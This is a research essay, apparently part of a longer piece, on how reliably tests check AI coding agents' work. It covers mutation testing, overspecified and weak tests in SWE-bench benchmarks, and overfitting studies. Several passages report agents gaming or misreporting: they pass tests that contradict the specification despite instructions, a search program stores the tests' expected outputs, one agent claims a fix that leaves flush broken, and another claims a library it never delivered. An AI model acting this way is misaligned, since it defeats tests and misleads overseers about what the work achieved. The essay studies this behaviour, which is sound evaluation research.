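Tests written against mutants helped more than tests written to improve coverage. The first batch of generated tests exposed a bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for lines that the batch had missed raised that to 198, and tests written against mutants raised it to 251. Harder tasks didn't have better tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent originally scored 45.89%, the new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

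Some of the rejections could be mistakes. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that one wrong patch that passes is enough to prove a test weak. A rejected patch is harder to interpret, because either the patch is wrong or the test is too strict. Yu and colleagues checked by hand and found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the developers' particular fix, so they corrected those tests. With those tasks excluded, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%.

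### Slips and misunderstandings

Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but overlook others. Only 14 involved mismatched types, boundary mistakes or off-by-one errors, the small slips that traditional mutants imitate by, say, changing a plus sign to a minus. Because all 100 patches had passed the original tests, which would already have caught many simple slips, the sample can't support their conclusion that modern models have largely solved surface-level correctness. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) is consistent with that conclusion, though. It reports that models learn to avoid syntax errors more easily than logic errors, which can come from misunderstanding what the code is for.

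People have misunderstandings too, as Knight and Leveson's students did about geometry. Mutation testing depends on whether a small change to a correct program can make it behave like the faulty one. Deleting one step from get produces the wrong cache, for example. An agent that took "least recently used" to mean "oldest" would deliberately write a cache that behaves the same way, perhaps with a completely different data structure, and the same tests would catch both.

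However, a cache with special cases for the visible tests may be far from a correct program. The competent programmer hypothesis then fails, and a high mutation score gives little assurance against such a cache.

Testers can also tailor mutants, which are deliberately faulty versions of a program, to a particular test suite. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) give a language model the problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and ask it for a wrong version that passes. Each success exposes a gap in the suite. But the model chose those faults to pass the tests, so the number of successes doesn't show how many ordinary faults would pass.

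### The flush that did nothing

A test can also run all the relevant code and still accept a repair that leaves the requested function broken. Programs often hold their output in a buffer, and flush sends it on at once. In the web framework Django, commands write through a wrapper around the real output stream. One issue was a request to make calling flush on the wrapper flush the underlying stream.

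*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) followed two small open models through two attempts each at this repair. Both times, Qwen3-Coder added a flush to the wrapper's write function but left the wrapper's own flush doing nothing. Devstral Small made flush work both times. All four patches passed Django's official test, and both Qwen attempts ended with a claim that the issue was fixed.

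The official test replaces the real stream with a stand-in that records calls. It writes "Working...", flushes, writes "OK", and finally checks whether the stand-in has received a flush. These are the flushes that Gao traced:

| Step in the test | Flushes with a correct fix | Flushes with Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | 0 | 1 |
| Call flush on the wrapper | 1 | 0 |
| Write "OK" | 0 | 1 |
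| Python cleans up the wrapper | 1 | 0 |
| **Has the stream received a flush?** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The check doesn't identify which call caused the flush. The cleanup row weakens the check further because Python apparently flushes the wrapper when destroying it, so a correct fix passes even if someone deletes the explicit flush from the test.

Gao then wrote a stricter check, which clears the record after a write and looks for a flush during the wrapper's flush call. The official fix and Devstral's patches passed, but Qwen's failed. Qwen's patch also broke writing to streams that have no flush function, which now causes an error.

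This is one issue and one distinct patch, so it doesn't give a failure rate, but it does show a weak oracle in real use. The official test already made the right calls, so what helped was clearing the record at the right moment, not adding coverage. Qwen's patch was only one line long, which shows that a fault can be small in the text, as the competent programmer hypothesis expects, and still leave the whole request undone.

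### Certifying that an accepted program is wrong

Gao could settle one case by reading the issue and tracing the calls, but an audit of thousands of programs needs a procedure for telling real faults from bad tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed one for AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site that accepts a program if it passes hidden tests written by experts. People wrote the 20,375 accepted programs in the audit, so the results are about the strength of the test suites, not about AI-written code.

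For each of 106 problems, a coding agent saw the problem statement and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the programs under audit. It built a set of up to 50 inputs intended to break faulty programs. A failure on one of these inputs counted only if it survived a chain of checks:

1. Eight accepted solutions to the problem agree on the expected output, and the program's output differs from it.
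2. The failure occurs again when the auditors rerun the program.
3. A larger vote, among 80 accepted programs, doesn't side with the accused program. Slow but simple brute-force solutions settle disputes.
4. The difference is more than a rounding error.
5. A separate checking program confirms that the problem statement permits the input. A language model wrote this checker from the statement alone, without seeing the failing inputs.

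With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the audit began with 729 repeatable failures that the official tests had missed. The larger vote removed 125 and rounding removed 15, which left 589 certified faulty programs, or 2.9% of the sample. Nearly one in five of the repeatable failures were false alarms, almost all from a single problem. Without that vote, the audit would have counted that problem's programs as faulty because of an error in the expected output.

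Xie and colleagues then applied the same checks to the findings of five agents. Individually, the agents certified between 514 and 597 programs as faulty, and together they certified 906, or 4.4%. The best agent missed about a third of the combined total, so some faulty programs probably remain. The legality check removed 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

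The votes rely on accepted programs, which may share a mistake. In a second experiment by Xie and colleagues, on the contest site Codeforces, several AI-written programs outvoted the correct answer with a wrong one in 15 cases. As one safeguard in the AtCoder audit, a separate set of reference solvers rechecked all 589 findings and contradicted none of the expected outputs.

The official tests were weak only in places. Xie and colleagues also reran 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. By this measure, the official tests caught 93.6% of them, and each agent's tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The agents' tests therefore make a good second check, but the official tests, which experts wrote, were slightly better on their own.

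These percentages are also much lower than in Ron and colleagues' missile-interception experiment, where 44% of the AI-written programs that passed a 200-input acceptance test later failed when tried on a million inputs. The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on the programs and the test suite, and the share an audit finds also depends on how thorough it is.

### Suites that agents write

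The AtCoder agents had a correct solution to consult and a short problem to cover. An agent that writes a new library has only a specification, which may be long. *TestSuiteBench* measures how well agents write tests in that position. It uses 165 of ProgramBench's programs and gives each one a new, much more detailed specification. The programs have an average of 74 mutants each, and every mutant violates one requirement. 73% of the mutants fail exactly one test in the reference suite. In a separate task, the agents write the program itself from the same specification.

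| Model | Mutants its tests detect | Its tests that the correct program passes | Reference tests its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the tests were correct, but they missed many faults. If an agent's program had faults like these mutants and the agent fixed everything that Opus 5's suite reported, about 45% of the faults would remain. Real faults may be easier to find, because the benchmark's construction favours mutants that very few tests expose.

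The agents mainly had trouble choosing what to test. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. Sol tested the command with one file, while Opus 5 used two and caught the fault. Weak checks also let faults through. When Opus 5's test requested a script for one command shell, another mutant returned a script for the wrong shell. The test missed this because it checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands.

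Combining tests from several models helped less than it did on AtCoder. Opus 5 alone detected 54% of the mutants in this comparison, and its tests combined with those of Sol and Gemini detected 59%. Raising Sol's reasoning setting from lowest to highest had a larger effect, increasing its score from 31.3% to 46.5% at about five times the cost. When Sol was given the projects' own documentation instead of the detailed specification, its score on 30 programs dropped from 25.5% to 4.0%. Agents that work from ordinary documentation may therefore write much weaker test suites than the ones scored in the table.

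A passing suite that an agent wrote for its own library is therefore poor evidence by itself. Outside measurement can improve the suite. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a system at Meta that keeps a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and adds coverage, and another that generates mutants and then writes tests to catch them. Agents seldom check their tests in these ways unprompted. Opus 5 tried making mutants on only 33 of the 165 programs.

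An agent also wrote ProgramBench's hidden tests, but this one could read the original source code. The tests cover a median of 86.2% of lines across the 100 original programs that Yang and colleagues measured. On 12 projects whose developers maintain a dedicated suite for the program's behaviour, average coverage was 62.2% for the generated tests and 66.1% for the developers' tests. To find tests with weak checks, Yang and colleagues ran a trivially wrong dummy program and removed the tests it passed. The dummy passed an average of 3.7% of tests before this removal, compared with 18.5% when the tests had not already been screened for weak checks. Removing those tests is sensible, but a dummy is about the easiest wrong program to catch.

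*TestSuiteBench* can't supply the missing mutation score for ProgramBench's hidden tests. Its reference suites are slightly trimmed versions of those tests, and it includes only mutants that fail at least one test in these suites. It therefore excludes any fault that ProgramBench's tests miss. Measuring the hidden tests would require new mutants made by someone who hadn't seen the tests.

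## How often does correct code fail?

When a program fails a test, someone has to know the right answer to tell whether the program or the test is wrong. Barr and colleagues call this the oracle problem in their survey. Benchmark designers usually avoid it by taking the answers from an existing program, so the tests also require that program's accidental behavior.

Suppose the original two-key cache returns the discarded key from put because its author once found that useful for debugging. The specification doesn't mention this return value. A script that records the original's behaviour will still produce a test that requires put c to return a. A correct cache whose put returns nothing will fail this test, so the test is unsound in Tretmans's sense.

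*TestJack* (2026) describes a system for auditing coding benchmarks. Its instructions to the auditing model call the specification "the oracle of record" and a reference patch "only a convenience oracle", so code that differs from the reference isn't defective if it satisfies the specification. Similarly, *Relic* (2026) says that designers may hide test instances but not requirements. If the public specification requires JSON and CSV support, a hidden test may use a JSON file that the agent has never seen, but not a YAML file.

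### Tasks that a strong model kept failing

The most quoted figure for bad tests, 59.4%, comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious problems in 82 of those tasks.

That rate applies only to the sampled failures, not to the whole benchmark. A sample of failures will contain unusually many bad tests, because even a good model will keep failing a task if its tests reject correct code. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate across all 500 would be 16%.

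In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description. Any fix without a function of that name fails before the tests can check what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. One sympy task came from a change that had fixed three issues. The agent received the text of only one issue but had to pass the tests for all three. A further 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI's summary describes all 59.4% as having tests that reject correct submissions, although the detailed account also includes faults in the task descriptions.

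Some models pass such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, code passes only if it includes a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of Django. An overspecified test can therefore favour a model that has seen the answer over an equally able one that hasn't.

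OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

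"Broken" also includes tasks whose tests are too weak, which can let incorrect code pass. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents' review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding those tasks leaves about 23% and 25%, which are better estimates of the share of tasks whose tests may reject correct code. They could still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

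### A question for two judges

Aggarwal and Hu looked for overspecified tests without a new round of expert review. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's specification and tests, but not the project's code or the original fix. The models had to imagine competent developers on the project who had read the specification but had seen neither the tests nor the fix, and judge whether every correct fix those developers wrote would pass the tests.

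A score of 1 or 2 means yes. A task scores 3 if the tests require one valid choice among several, such as an exact message, and 4 if they check the fix's implementation, for example by calling a private function. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task only when both models score it 3 or 4.

One flagged task concerns a Django widget for choosing dates, which crashed if a request contained an extremely large year, month or day. The issue specifies that the crash should stop, but not what the widget should return. The test passes only if the widget returns exactly the text "0-0-0". A developer might reasonably stop the crash by returning the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

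Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks with known answers. The overspecified examples were tasks that OpenAI's annotators had unanimously rejected for strict tests, and SWE-bench Pro tasks whose narrow tests other researchers had since repaired. The sound examples were tasks that the annotators had cleared and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions solved, with noticeably different patches. Aggarwal and Hu used some of these tasks to develop the instructions and 206 others to test them. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol on its own flagged 18% of the sound tasks, so requiring the judges to agree reduced the number of sound tasks flagged.

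The four false flags are debatable. In each, both judges named a choice that the specification does leave open, such as the order of a list, but nearly every agent happened to pick the option the test required.

The judges flagged 23% of all Verified tasks and 35% of all Pro tasks. They caught 97% of the known overspecified tasks from the original SWE-bench, but only 78% of those from Pro. Adjusting for these misses and a 4% false-flag rate would change the estimates to about 21% for Verified and 42% for Pro. The adjustment is rough because the known examples were clear cases and Aggarwal and Hu had no sound Pro tasks on which to measure false flags.

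### Running the rejected patches again

On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones. Strict tests would produce this gap, but so would harder tasks. To separate the two explanations, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches for 108 flagged tasks. Each patch failed tests written for the fix but broke no existing behaviour that the tests covered.

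Opus 5.5 then edited the tests to loosen only what the specification leaves open. An edit counted as valid if the unfixed code still failed, the original fix still passed, and patches that had passed before still passed. The model made valid edits for 93 tasks and declined to edit the other 15, judging that their tests matched the specification. With the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

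Weaker tests let more patches through whether or not the originals were too strict. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 unflagged tasks, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the deleted requirement had covered.

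Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of correct patches. In another run, the model received no findings from the judges and could decline any task. It declined all 79 controls, and 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. These results support the flags, although Opus 5.5 was also one of the judges and may partly have repeated its own judgments.

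Counting every newly passing patch as correct would give each top-30 submission between 33 and 60 more solved tasks out of 500. Only 43 tasks separate the first submission from the thirtieth, so these unequal gains would change the rank of 28 of the 30. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) states that a ranking is reliable only if the gaps between neighbouring agents exceed both the statistical error from a limited number of tasks and the error from wrong verdicts.

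Looser tests raised scores by a median of 9 percentage points, while Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered them by an average of 14.6. Subtracting one from the other would not give a true score, because each figure probably includes some mistaken verdicts.

### Names that nobody could guess

The pylint test that imports get_annotation has plenty of company. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes a search for new names that the original fix defines and the tests use, or the reverse. Among 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 66 had at least one. (The 131 were not a random sample, because every task had to yield names under two broader search methods.)

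An experiment on 68 tasks of this kind measured the effect of telling agents those names, along with each function's arguments and the location of any new file:

| Model | Solved without the declarations | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 of 68 | 50 of 68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 of 68 | 20 of 68 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 of 68 | 10 of 68 |

These are gains of 12 to 19 percentage points. For Luna, the names alone made no difference (it solved 37), so a function's arguments and file probably mattered more than its name. Each model had one attempt per task, and on three other Python benchmarks the gains were small or absent. The declarations may also have helped agents work out a design, so some of the gains may not reflect false rejects.

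Library benchmarks mostly avoid the naming problem. Commit0 leaves the public function names in place, and ProgramBench tests commands instead of functions. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), the agent writes a project from a requirements document and a published interface contract, and must pass a hidden suite. The remaining disputes are about behaviour, such as the wording of errors or the treatment of odd input. The SWE-bench rates come from short issue reports, not documentation for a whole library, so they may not apply to these benchmarks. But a library's test suite is much longer. If each test independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being overspecified, a suite of 770 would have a 54% chance of containing at least one such test. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one is enough to fail a correct program.

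### What each remedy costs

Designers can screen out the bad tasks. The two judges cost Aggarwal and Hu $94 for 1,343 tasks, far less than a panel of engineers would. The main drawback is that screening removes many of the longest tasks. The judges flagged 13% of the Verified tasks that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes, but 58% of the 45 expected to take more than an hour. Removing the flagged tasks would leave only 19 of those 45.

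*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a stricter screen that can keep hard tasks. Three models from different families read each specification alongside its hidden tests, and all three must agree that it gives a competent engineer everything relevant. In the first round, the models reported missing detail 8,539 times. All 4,404 specifications in the final benchmark have approval from all three models, including the specifications for 575 tasks that no blind attempt had solved.

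Designers can add the missing detail to the specification and leave the task and the tests unchanged. For *FeatureArc* (2026), an agent reads the original change and its tests, then writes a contract listing the necessary names, arguments, constants and error messages. A scan then looks for names that the tests use but the specification omits. *TestSuiteBench* goes further and has an agent extend each specification until that document alone is enough to write a program that passes every test. This eliminates false rejects by definition, because any accident in the original program becomes part of the specification. For the cache, the designers would add a line requiring `put` to return the discarded key, even if no customer wants it.

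Extra detail can also give away the solution. In the experiment on 68 tasks, DeepSeek solved 29.4% with the bare declarations and 72.1% when it also had descriptions of what each function does, written by a model that had read the original fix. For a task about language settings, the full version of the hint gives the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the exception to raise. Some designers therefore remove detail as well. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, hides parts of the description in 56 tasks because those parts hinted at the implementation.

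Loosening the test works well when the specification makes clear what the code must do. In one *Longtail-SWE* task, the tests rightly checked that the code accepts a description stored in one text format, but they also required it to convert descriptions from another format, which the task never asked for. After the designers removed the conversion check, the same three patches from Opus 5.5 passed, and the tests still checked that the code accepts the first format.

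An overspecified test rejects some results that the specification permits. Loosening the test can let wrong code pass if it then also accepts results that the specification forbids. For example, a test for reading an absent key from a cache might demand one exact error message, though the specification requires only an error. Changing the test to accept any error fixes this. But if the test is changed to accept anything except a stored value, a cache that returns an empty value without signaling an error will also pass.

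Checking a repaired test on known programs won't necessarily reveal that it is too loose. Another pylint issue was a request for the tool to stop keeping data in its old folder and follow a standard that puts such data under ~/.local/share. The original test required a cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed. The loosened test accepts any absolute path that names pylint, apart from the old folder and anything directly in the home directory. All 30 patches then passed, including one that uses the location named in the issue. As Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge, /tmp/pylint would pass too, although nothing in the issue supports it. Their checks could not catch this problem because the unfixed code fails the loosened test and the original fix passes it. Accepting only the two defensible directories would have been safer, but someone would have had to identify them.

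If the agent can run the original program, as in MirrorCode, nobody has to add hints or weaken tests. A high score then shows that the agent can imitate the program, including its mistakes, which may not be what a customer with only the documentation needs.

Designers can also prevent some of these disputes by having different authors write the tests and the reference program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has them work from the same behavioural specification in separate workspaces, and new tests must fail on the previous version of the reference and pass on the new one. If the test author demands a particular error message and the reference author has chosen another, the designers find out before they grade any agent. This requires a second implementation, though, and both authors may make the same unstated assumption.

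Agents aren't yet reliable enough to do this work alone. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents, including ones running Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote checks from 291 natural-language specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of them, and the false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification requires. In the benchmark with separate authors, people also inspect the tests before and after trial runs with agents.

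## What changes when the agent can run the tests?

Suppose the two-key cache comes with one visible test: put a, put b, get a, put c, then get a, which must return a's value. An agent whose first draft ignores reads will fail it. The proper fix is to make get move the pair it reads to the back. But the agent could instead add a rule that a put right after a successful read never discards the key just read. With room for only two keys, that rule gives the right result on all 7,776 five-call sequences over three keys.

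The rule fails in ordinary use, because programs usually look for a key first and store it only if it is missing. After put a, put b and get a, such a program calls get c, receives an error, and calls put c. The call before the put was a failed read, so the rule doesn't apply, and the cache discards a, the key used most recently. This code overfits to the tests, meaning that it passes them without meeting the specification behind them. Overfitting need not involve cheating, since nothing in this code refers to a test and the rule could be an honest attempt at the specification.

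### Fifty tries at the same suite

Passing the tests is good evidence that code is correct if wrong code would probably have failed. When an agent revises its code until the suite passes, the grader never sees the versions that failed, so a pass becomes likely even for an agent that can't write correct code.

Suppose a wrong program has a 2% chance of passing the suite. If an agent makes 50 wrong attempts, and they are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

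1 − 0.98^50 ≈ **64%**.

After 35 attempts, this agent is already more likely than not to have passed at least once. An agent that always writes correct code and always passes is 50 times as likely as this one to pass on a single attempt. With 50 attempts each, it is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass at least once, so a pass hardly helps to tell them apart.

Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that has misread the specification may repeat the same mistake 50 times and fail every time, which would make the chance lower than 64%. But the agent also learns from each failure what to change, so later attempts are more likely to pass, and some of the changes may help the code pass the tests without making it correct. We can't tell from the calculation how much this matters in practice. Researchers first measured it in tools that repair programs automatically.

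### Repairs that passed

Automated program repair tools start with a faulty program that fails some of its tests, and they try small edits until every test passes. One of them, GenProg, deletes code or copies it from elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch removes the defect.

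| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the patches weren't even plausible, because the tools had accepted them on very weak checks. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited normally, not that its output was right. Of the 181 plausible patches, only 12 were correct. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only deleted functionality. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the defect, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. One set of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff and reopened a known security hole.

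Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. Kali found correct patches for three defects and plausible ones for 27, while GenProg found correct patches for two and plausible ones for 18. They also gave GenProg better tests, including one to expose each of its wrong patches. GenProg then produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added tests for those, it produced none. The better tests kept wrong patches from being accepted but didn't lead to any more correct repairs, probably because GenProg could generate few correct ones.

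In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting with a second test suite. They used hundreds of faulty student-written versions of six short C programs from an introductory course. For each program, the instructor had written one suite from the specification. The second suite, mostly generated by a tool, was designed to cover every branch of a correct solution. Two automatic repair tools, GenProg and RSRepair, used the instructor's suite to patch the faulty versions. For both repair tools, the median patch that passed all of the instructor's tests passed only 75% of the second suite.

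Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. They were much worse when the tools worked from the generated suite and the patches were graded on the instructor's. One student's program, which returned the median of three numbers, passed five of six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. One of GenProg's patches made it pass all six generated tests but only five of the instructor's. Three of the six generated inputs contained repeated numbers, which hid the broken logic.

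The students overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them and the tools. The students never saw the instructor's tests and learned only how many their code had passed, so a score alone can be enough to cause overfitting.

Later repair studies found similar problems. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study by Le and others in which 73% to 81% of patches overfitted the tests. AI agents can read the specification and write new code, so these rates don't apply to them.

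### The gap between visible and held-out scores

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with AI agents. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. An average of 93 held-out tests combine those features. For a SQL database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while one held-out query may need all three. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference implementation passes both suites.

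The measure is the gap between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. Over about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests almost regardless of the model, while their held-out scores varied widely. Weaker models had larger gaps, but even the strongest had some gap.

The gap also grew with program size, by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference implementation's lines of code (28 in the paper's abstract). This figure is for the 90th percentile of runs, so it describes some of the worst cases, not the typical one. The fit is also weak, with code size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some of the rest may be noise from small test suites. The SQL database has only 11 held-out tests, so one failure lowers its score by 9 points.

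Further attempts did not reliably close the gap. A search program ran the agents repeatedly and selected which version to develop further. In one run on the C compiler task, the search had already found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Because it selected for the visible score, it then rejected this compiler in favor of a program that stored the visible tests' expected outputs and passed 97% of those tests but 0% of the held-out ones.

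### Gaming or honest failure?

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues interpret the gap as reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the goal behind it. They reason that a program meeting the specification would pass both suites, so a gap shows that the agent gamed the visible one. But an agent that tries to meet the specification and gets the combinations wrong will also leave a gap.

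Most of their evidence fits honest failure better. When they inspected the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits. Much more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share the information that a combined query needs. They acknowledge that this isn't deliberate. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests a lack of ability.

Showing the agents tests of combined features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. If agents had been neglecting the combinations only because no visible test checked them, the extra tests should have helped more consistently.

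A gap between visible and held-out test scores can appear even when nobody has optimised for the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite from SpecBench's. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for the compiler task and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the earlier suite never checked for. The 14.5-point gap can't come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests, but it does show overfitting to the earlier suite. Agents that worked on SpecBench's own compiler task had a median gap of 55 points, though some of the difference between the two gaps could be due to weaker compilers.

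The gap is therefore better evidence of overfitting than of gaming. The two need different remedies, since telling an agent not to game the tests won't help if it can't make the features work together. A useful control would be to have the same agents write the programs without visible tests and compare their scores on both suites.

### A library that the tests never reached

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) did include runs without tests in *Building to the Test*. They asked two commercial agents to rewrite a table component written for React, a framework for building web interfaces, as a reusable library for Angular, another such framework. Both agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They could read the original component's source code, which served as the specification.

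The 222 tests operate a table in a browser, so they need a demo, a small application that displays the table. In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them and see their names and results, but not their source. Half of those runs came with a warning to treat the tests as a development aid, not the goal.

| Agent | Without the tests | With the tests and the warning | With the tests, no warning |
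|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, **222**, **222** |
| GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | **221**, **222**, 161 | **222**, **221**, **221** |

The agent that scored 161 had the tests available but never ran them. In the seven runs in bold, the demo bypassed part of the library the agent was supposed to build. For example, the demo contained its own code for sorting rows, while the library's sorting code was unused or missing. One of the runs that scored 221 had no library, only a single 1,758-line application file, although the agent's final message said it had implemented the reusable parts.

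For the cache, this would be like testing a web page that has its own working cache. The page could pass every test even if the library's `put` and `get` did nothing.

To check that the code was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled it. They replaced only the body of a library function with one that does nothing, then reran the related tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's column-resizing code disabled. The same change to a Claude library that its demo did use reduced the score to 17. They disabled all 12 library parts that the reading of the code had marked as present but bypassed, and no score changed. Disabling three parts that the demos did use always caused failures. This is mutation testing with a very large fault, and it shows whether the tests run the code the customer asked for.

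The sample is small, with one task, two agents and three runs for each combination of agent and instructions. Seven bypasses in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 85%, even for this task and this mix of agents and prompts. The comparison with the first six runs is also uneven, because those agents delivered no demo and the researchers wrote one for each library, designed to call the library's code. Those runs couldn't show a bypass, and their scores depend a little on the researchers' demos. Correcting one demo lowered a score from 170 to 148.

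The tests checked only behaviour that the specification required, but they couldn't check whether the library produced it, because the agent supplied the demo. If the graders had supplied the demo, as they did for the first six runs, a missing or broken library would have lost marks. Commit0's tests, which are also available to the agent, avoid this problem by calling the library's functions directly.

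### When a test contradicts the specification

The clearest way to see whether an agent is following the tests or the specification is to make the two conflict. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 contest-style programming problems. They either changed one expected value to a wrong one or added a check that contradicted an existing one. The agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken these instructions.

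In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory checks, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong value. The models tested are more than a year old, so the rates may not describe current agents. Stronger models generally passed more often, although the newer Claude models passed less often than an older one. Models also passed more often on tasks that were originally easy. SpecBench instead found larger gaps for weaker models and larger programs. This difference makes sense if SpecBench mostly measures what agents can build, while *ImpossibleBench* measures what they do when following the specification means failing a test.

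The conditions made a large difference:

- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced these passes almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, unaltered tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and still prevented some of the violations.
- **Repeated submissions.** Feedback and further attempts raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.
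- **Instructions.** On the contradictory contest problems, GPT-5 passed 92% with the loosest wording and 1% with the strictest. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where stricter wording lowered its rate from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

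Contradictions this blatant are probably rare in real test suites, so these rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But real suites contain faulty tests. An agent that treats every visible test as binding will violate the specification whenever a test contradicts it, and the violation won't be visible from a perfect score.

### Why show the tests at all?

Visible tests often lead to better software. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Claude's code passed between 165 and 189 of the 222 tests when the agent worked without them, and all 222 in each of six runs when it had them. In four of those six runs, the demo used the library throughout, and those four libraries did reproduce more of the original's behaviour. Claude may have done better partly because it kept working. Its runs took 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, and in the longer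 runs it ran the tests 35 to 114 times. One Claude agent without the tests considered trying its table in a browser but decided that its own unit tests were enough, and its code failed 33 of the 222 tests.

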